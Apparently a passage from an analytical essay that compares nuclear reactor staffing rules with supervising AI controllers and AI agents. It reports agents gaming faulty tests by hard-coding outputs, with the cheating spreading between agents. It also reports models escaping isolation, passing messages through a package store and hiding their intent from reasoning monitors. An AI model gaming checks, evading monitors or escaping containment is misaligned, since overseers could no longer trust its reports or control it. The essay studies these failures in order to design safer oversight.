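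A good argument for automating inspections is that sensors can watch equipment continuously and record small trends that a worker on a daily round would miss. According to the study, moving maintenance workers off site would have a negligible effect on safety, and the main risk would be unplanned shutdowns. That is reasonable for a pump that only helps make electricity, but less convincing for idle backup equipment, which a person or machine must test periodically to confirm that it will start.

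**Emergencies.** Staff at a distant centre can declare an emergency and telephone the authorities. The proposed rule allows for some people taking part in the response remotely and for companies using off-site emergency centres. But somebody near the reactor has to keep the public away, help anyone who is hurt and measure radiation if the fixed instruments fail. At a mine, the mine's own workers would probably do this. The emergency plan should list their names and how quickly they can arrive, and they should practise the response.

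### Where US policy stands

By December 2026 a developer had several possible routes, and none came with finished guidance on remote and autonomous operation.

In its July 2025 plans, the NRC staff aimed to draft near-term guidance that summer for applications under the older rules, Parts 50 and 52. The guidance would adapt Part 53's screening tests for self-reliant plants and cover the exemptions that a remote or autonomous plant needs. The staff planned longer-term guidance, which would also cover Part 53, for summer 2027. These plans were not official NRC positions.

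The Part 53 tests are a good starting point, because a reactor that needs human help in an accident is a poor candidate for running with nobody on site. But the tests are about controlling accidents, so a plant could pass all five before anyone has worked out how to handle a corrupted data link, a fire in its electrical room or simultaneous alarms from reactors in eight towns.

The proposed microreactor rule, Part 57, would classify plants by a simpler test than Part 53 does. A plant would count as "operator-independent", and could use GLROs, if it needed no operator action to stay within the rule's dose limit. The NRC considers credible operator and maintenance errors separately, for example in deciding how strict a plant's fitness-for-duty programme must be. The hypothetical reactor whose cooling dampers a worker could leave shut fails one of the Part 53 tests, but it might qualify as operator-independent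 under Part 57. The final rule should close that gap, since nobody would be on site to notice the shut dampers.

The law-firm summary *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC also asked the public for views on remote and autonomous operation, so the agency evidently had not decided. The comment period closed on 15 June. The presidential order of May 2025 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The NRC had not completed the rule by 22 October, when it announced a different one as its first major reactor rule under the order.

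A company that builds a hundred identical reactors would like a single staffing plan approved for all of them. Gavrilas (2025), in *Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations*, asked the Commissioners to let the NRC staff approve standard operating programmes along with a standard design. With other changes, the NRC could then license a later copy in about seven months. Standard programmes would work well for training or routine procedures, but fire response and security depend on the site, so a plan that suits a military base may fail at a mine. An error in a standard programme would also be repeated at every site.

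*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2025) records the Commissioners' decision that a factory-built microreactor holding fuel is not "in operation" as long as it has features that prevent a chain reaction. Operation begins when someone removes those features. The decision could ease staffing requirements, because the old rule requires operators for any unit that holds fuel.

The Department of Energy (DOE), not the NRC, authorised the test reactors that started in 2026. An NRC rule completed in October lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorised by DOE or the Department of War. Applicants must still meet NRC requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously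 authorized* (2026) reports that the NRC then issued guidance, which took effect on 23 November.

A DOE test reactor could become the quickest source of real evidence about unattended operation. It could run for months while its staff watched without intervening, and its owner could deliberately cut the data link to see how the reactor responded. But a national laboratory has its own guards, firefighters and engineers a short drive away. An applicant who wanted to use the results for a remote town would have to explain who would do those jobs there.

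In Canada and Britain, a company must justify its own staffing, and the regulator judges the case without a fixed table of operators like the American one. This approach is closer to Part 53 than to the old US rule, and it gives a microreactor developer more room to propose an unusual crew. The developer still has to answer the same questions about the link, the fleet and the empty site.

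## Does the reasoning hold when the automation is an AI system?

Most of the automation behind NuScale's small crew follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. An AI system learns its behaviour from data, so engineers often cannot predict what it will do in conditions unlike its training data. The case for three operators depended on knowing what the machinery would do if people did nothing, and AI makes part of that harder to predict.

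How much harder this is depends on the job. In a reactor, a *learned controller* could adjust the power while a conventional protection system stays ready to shut the reactor down. Elsewhere, a few people might supervise hundreds of *AI agents*, programs that plan and carry out tasks, such as writing software, with little human direction.

The NRC's 2021 approval covers neither arrangement. The table applies NuScale's premises to both arrangements and adds two premises that the approval partly took for granted: that the list of accidents is complete and that the modules are independent of each other. The NuScale column comes from the published record. The verdicts in the other two columns are the author's inference, though some rest on published experiments and incidents.

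| Premise | NuScale's twelve modules | Learned controller behind independent protection | A few people supervising many AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state without human action | Yes, for at least 72 hours | Holds if the controller cannot block shutdown or cooling | Partly: a halt stops new actions but does not undo old ones |
| Bounded list of failures | Yes, with one known gap over diluted coolant | Holds for the equipment the controller can move | Weak for open-ended work |
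| Time to respond | 72 hours, or about 30 to 90 minutes in rare events | Holds | Varies from seconds to days |
| Simple actions for one person | Two, both easy to recognise | Holds | Halting is simple, but knowing when to halt is not |
| Faithful simulator | Good, but never compared with a real plant | Holds for the physics, but retraining calls for new tests | Weak |
| Independence between units | Mostly, with a shared pool | Weaker if every module runs the same model | Weak if agents share a model, files or messages |
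| Displays that show the true state | Yes, with a separate safety display | Holds if the readings bypass the AI | Weak where agents write their own reports |
| Trained crew | Rules require it | Needs training on when to distrust the controller | No operator's licence exists |

### What a learned controller does

Researchers have worked on learned reactor control since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). Several studies found that controllers trained with reinforcement learning followed changes in power more closely than a conventional control loop with fixed settings.

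Some of this work would take over a job that operators now do. When a reactor changes its output to match demand, the amount of xenon in the fuel changes too. Xenon absorbs neutrons, and most of it comes from the decay of radioactive iodine that fission produces. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) uses this equation for xenon in each of six layers of a simulated core:

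dX/dt = γ_X N P + λ_I I − (λ_X + σ_X N P) X

X and I are the amounts of xenon and iodine, P is the power, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms are the xenon produced directly by fission and by the decay of iodine. The last term is the xenon lost by decaying or absorbing neutrons. When power falls, neutrons immediately destroy less xenon, while the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying into more. Xenon therefore builds up for hours, and someone has to compensate by adjusting the boron in the coolant. In this model, the controller's output represents the boron changes a human operator would make, and the controller receives the turbine's planned output 30 minutes in advance.

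A conventional optimiser can choose these changes by predicting how the plant would respond to different actions, but repeating that calculation takes a lot of computing. *Behaviour cloning* instead trains a faster program to copy the optimiser's choices from examples. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) applies this method to a problem with 52 variables, and acknowledges that it is difficult to derive safety guarantees for the result from statistical theory. One likely reason is that small errors build on each other. The copy may match the optimiser closely in conditions like its examples, but each small mistake moves the plant further from those conditions, and the next mistake may be larger.

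An advanced controller doesn't have to use machine learning. *GURU* (2026) describes a simulated 100-kilowatt microreactor whose controller predicts the effect of turning the control drums. Its engineers ran hundreds of detailed neutron simulations at different drum angles, fitted smooth curves to the results and put those curves into a simplified physics model. An engineer can check each curve against the simulations. A developer who wants to reduce staffing should probably prefer this kind of controller where it performs well enough, because the regulator has to take less on trust.

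### Assuming the worst command

A safety case doesn't have to guarantee how the controller behaves if the reactor stays safe whatever the controller does. Analysts can assume the worst command the equipment can carry out and check whether the protection system and the reactor's physics would still keep the reactor safe.

Suppose a learned controller turns a microreactor's control drums at full speed to raise power. The motors add at most 0.01 dollars of reactivity per second, and the protection system shuts the reactor down at 110% of full power. Starting from full power, and ignoring the helpful effect of the warming fuel, the reactor reaches that limit in about 7 seconds. By then the drums have added about 0.07 dollars, far below the danger point of 1 dollar. These are the author's illustrative numbers. The analysis does not depend on how likely the controller is to give such a command,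 or why it might.

For this to work, the speed limit has to come from the motor or the gears, not from the controller's software. The protection system also needs its own sensors, because a faulty shared sensor could give both systems the same wrong reading. The controller must also be unable to interfere with cooling, such as by closing the dampers in the earlier microreactor example. The Purdue experiment, with its one weak rod, met most of these conditions.

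The quality of the controller still matters, because protection systems occasionally fail. If the controller causes n dangerous upsets a year and the protection system fails to stop a share q of them, the expected number of unprotected upsets a year is:

f = n × q

If a protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, a controller that triggers it once in ten years leads to one unprotected upset in a million years. With the same protection system, a controller that triggers it ten times a year leads to one in 10,000 years, which is a hundred times as often. A regulator could reasonably limit how often a learned controller may trigger a shutdown, and require the owner to return to conventional control if the plant exceeds the limit.

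A second weakness appears when a plant has several reactors. If all twelve modules run copies of the same learned controller, an unusual cold snap or a bad update could produce the same wrong response in each, and all twelve might then shut down safely at once. NuScale's test crews handled such a shutdown, though without time pressure. Using copies of one model could make this event much more common, so the staffing analysis should include it as an expected upset.

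### When the AI advises the crew

Researchers are also applying AI to diagnosis. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* cites a 2020 paper on using reinforcement learning to help operators monitor safety functions and a 2023 paper on using it to diagnose equipment faults. For a small crew, these uses may be riskier than letting a model move the drums, although they look more cautious because a person still makes the decision.

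The protection system limits what a controller can do, but it does less to limit a crew that acts on bad advice. Suppose a NuScale crew has to choose how to add water to a module. An AI adviser wrongly infers from ambiguous signals that the emergency cooling valves have stayed shut, and recommends adding water to the reactor vessel. If the valves have opened and diluted water has collected below the core, that advice could lead the crew towards the mistake that worried the NRC reviewer Lu. The operators would have to take several deliberate steps to make that mistake, but the adviser could give them a convincing reason for each one.

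An AI adviser would also weaken the case for removing the shift technical advisor (STA). That case relied partly on displays driven by sensor readings. If the same AI system interpreted the readings and recommended what to do, one error could corrupt both the crew's information about the plant and the advice, and a crew of three has few people to disagree with the AI.

A designer can avoid much of this by keeping the ordinary safety display separate from the AI and visible to the whole crew. NuScale or another developer could then repeat its simulator scenarios with an AI adviser that gives wrong advice in some runs, and count how often the crew follows the bad advice. Until a developer has such results, it should not treat the adviser as a replacement for a crew member.

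### How regulators classify AI

The NRC has a scale for how much an AI system does without people. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reported that officials ranked systems in a draft plan by how people and machines interact. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Dennis, Lalain and colleagues, 2023), has five levels. The examples in the last column are the author's.

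| Level | Who decides | Example at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | An operator works out the boron changes |
| 1 | People, with AI insights that do not affect safety or control | AI suggests a date for routine office work |
| 2 | People, who check and carry out AI recommendations | AI recommends which water supply to use |
| 3 | AI, with people supervising | A learned controller turns the drums while an operator watches |
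| 4 | AI, without people supervising | The same controller runs a reactor at an empty site |

The scale puts the adviser at level 2 and the controller at level 3. That order is sensible for human involvement, but it could mislead someone who used it to decide crew size. With a strong protection system, a level 3 controller may be less able to cause an accident than a level 2 adviser whose recommendations the crew has learned to accept.

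A joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) considers both the consequences of an AI failure and the system's autonomy, according to the trade publication NEI Magazine (unrelated to the Nuclear Energy Institute). Considering consequences is useful because choosing the wrong water supply could have serious consequences at any level of autonomy. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Briefing slides published by WINS (2024) list existing safety and security engineering principles as a topic. This fits the argument for a learned controller behind independent protection, which relies mostly on existing principles.

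Parts of the regulators' description of AI are hard to reconcile with how the NRC judged NuScale's crew. Dennis and colleagues define AI partly by its ability to "go beyond defined results and scenarios", while the three-operator case depended on defined scenarios. The three regulators also see a benefit in retraining AI as new information arrives, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. Retraining could improve a controller, but the simulator evidence applies to the earlier version. An owner could keep the evidence valid by freezing the model between approved updates and rerunning the hardest tests after each update, but this would lose some of the benefit of retraining.

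In October 2024, the NRC finished a review of gaps in its rules for AI. According to NEI Magazine, the agency found its guidance on safety-related software adequate for AI but said extra guidance might be needed, and it identified training and human-factors engineering as another gap. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who led work on the agency's AI plan, said the existing regulations were fairly flexible. Flexible rules let an applicant propose an AI system, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough.

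The NRC's newer *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI. The NRC also discussed its progress on regulatory and technical questions at a workshop on 15 September 2026. A developer who wanted to credit an AI adviser in a staffing plan would still have to base most of the argument on the ordinary staffing and human-factors rules.

### Stopping an AI agent

AI companies face a similar staffing question. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem in 2026, and no supervisor could read everything they did. The company has published more than most AI companies about how it would stop its agents.

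OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes layers of protection, which are training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what they do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors all their activity during research. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output also stops if that system goes down.

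That last feature closely resembles a good reactor design. Many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, so a loss of power drops the rods into the core. OpenAI's version likewise needs no one to act when the stopping system fails. The company also built the stop into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to remember to include a stop function.

However, the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system decides to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. In September, a training agent used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the company's document, reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking 3 minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. A 35-second halt is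 less than half a percent of that time. OpenAI's system now pauses a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in that case. A person may still need to judge whether other events are dangerous.

Stopping an AI agent also does not necessarily make the situation safe, because its earlier actions can continue to have effects. A program it started on another computer may still be running, a customer may act on its email, and other software may depend on code it changed. After a reactor shuts down, engineers know almost exactly how much heat remains and how it will fall over the next day. No formula gives the remaining harm from an agent in advance, because it depends on what the agent had permission to do.

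OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats *safety cases*, structured arguments that use evidence to show that a risk is acceptable, as a goal. It says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because AI systems become complex in new ways as their abilities grow. Unlike most of the table above, this comparison is published, but it comes from a company with an interest in being allowed to continue training. The point still seems right. NuScale missed the diluted coolant problem in a system that obeys well-known physics, so a complete list of what a much more capable agent could do is a lot to expect.

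### When one agent's failure spreads

The newest evidence weakens the premise of independence more than any other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating by one agent leads others to cheat.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test might expect 7 for an input whose correct answer is 6. An honest agent could submit correct code that fails the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could break the instructions by writing code that returns 7 only for that input. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected.

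| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates, working alone | 7% |
| Empty team record, with a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Finding a fault in one reactor module doesn't make the other modules more likely to develop it, but agents can learn how to repeat a fault from a record of it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, which is an easy change to try.

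Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and put one agent that always cheated in each network. Each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours. When the honest agents that Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying may not explain all of that difference, because in a separate experiment, agents sometimes cheated after seeing honest teammates fail the test.

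The experiments show that agents can fail together under fairly ordinary conditions, but they don't give a rate that applies to every team. Most used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task had a test that no honest solution could pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

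Agents may also create connections that nobody intended. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have been separate left messages for one another as files in an internal service for storing software packages. They also used this service to reach the internet. NuScale's engineers know which pool and power supplies their modules share, but in this case the agents turned a storage service into a shared system themselves.

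A standard calculation from reactor risk analysis shows why this matters for staffing. Suppose an agent's work goes through two checks, and each misses an error one time in 100. If the checks are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If one-tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both checks, the chance that both miss is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about one in 925, or nearly 11 times as often. Two checks that use the same AI model could easily share a blind spot of this kind. A third copy of the model would help much less than a test that works differently.

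### When no agent checks the whole job

Even honest agents can produce a dangerous result if each one looks only at its own part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

In one job, the agents had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible on the 100 test patients because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

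The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the team on a different job.

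Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because another AI model classified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome. The link was also weaker in the news task.

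Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and give one programmer agent authority over the safety of the whole system, including permission to change files other agents had written.

The author draws the parallel with the STA, and it is only partial. Both roles make someone responsible for the state of the whole system. But Dennis Bley valued an adviser who didn't operate any controls, while the safety lead in these experiments was useful partly because it could fix things. The two views are compatible if they address different problems. Bley worried about a crew that shares a mistaken belief, while the agent teams mostly failed because no member checked. A team of agents might need both a safety lead and a separate observer, perhaps one that uses a different model.

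### How much can a person review?

Neither Vaid nor Srinivasan and colleagues put a person in charge of the agents, so their results show what a supervisor would need to catch but don't measure how much of it one would catch. NuScale, by contrast, tested its crews on the job they were supposed to do.

A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 agents each take 30 significant actions an hour, and 3 of those 3,000 actions are harmful. An automatic monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises about 33 alarms an hour, fewer than 3 of which are real. If each alarm takes a person 4 minutes to check, checking them all takes 131 minutes of work every hour, more than two people can do even without a break. About 11 in 12 alarms would be false, so the people checking them would probably become less careful.

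Companies therefore put more AI between the agents and the people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response, starting with *probes* (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity) and continuing with AI reviewers and investigators. This makes the human workload manageable, but the person sees only what the four layers pass on. Someone remotely monitoring a microreactor fleet has the same problem, but a trained operator can interpret a reactor's raw temperatures, while the raw activity of an AI model is very hard for a person to interpret.

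The display can also become less reliable when someone uses it for control. Vaid cites earlier research in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers used the monitor to penalise the model during training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. A reactor thermometer may fail, but using its readings to correct the temperature doesn't train the thermometer to give false ones.

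A useful trial would copy NuScale's method. Experimenters would have crews of one, three and six people supervise the same fleet of agents for a full shift, with a few harmful actions hidden in ordinary work. They would measure how many harmful actions each crew stopped, how quickly, and how much good work it stopped by mistake. Some harmful actions should involve several agents acting together, because a crew that catches single errors may still miss a pattern across agents.

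### Rebuilding the premises around AI agents

A few people may still be able to supervise many agents. NuScale designed a plant that needed very little from its operators, rather than making them fast enough to control a dangerous one. A company can try to do the same with agents by restricting what their mistakes can affect.

For example, a company might use 50 agents to repair faults in its software. Each agent works on its own copy of the code and cannot access the internet or see the other agents' work. No change reaches customers until it passes hidden tests and a person approves it. If anything goes wrong, the company deletes the copies.

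This arrangement recreates several of NuScale's premises. Deleting the copies leaves the system in a safe state, and the software can do this automatically if the supervisor doesn't respond. An unapproved change can wait a week without hurting anyone, so the supervisor has time. Separate copies also keep the agents from sharing a record, which is how cheating spread in Vaid's experiments, although all 50 agents may still make the same mistake if they use the same model. These are the author's inferences, but Vaid's results support parts of the design. Vaid recommends hidden tests before a system labels any work as accepted. When a fresh agent received only a previous agent's notes, earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference, with 39% cheating against 32% in the comparison group.

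This approach depends on the software barriers holding, and OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 show that capable models can find gaps in them. An independent way to cut the power or the network is therefore worth having even if the barriers look sound. The restrictions also make an agent less useful, because one that can't send email or change a live system can't do many of the jobs that companies want done. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, the company gives it access to the internet, internal messages and source code, and relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

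The hardest premise to recreate is that the human's action is simple. In the example, rejecting a bad change takes one click, which is as easy as any action NuScale's operators take. But the reviewer first has to read the code and work out whether it is wrong, whereas NuScale's operators get a clear signal that a module needs water. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, one person can approve about 24 changes in an eight-hour day, whether the company runs 50 agents or 5,000. A company that took the staffing question seriously would limit approved changes to that number, or find a test that could replace the reviewer and isn't prone to the same mistakes as the agents.
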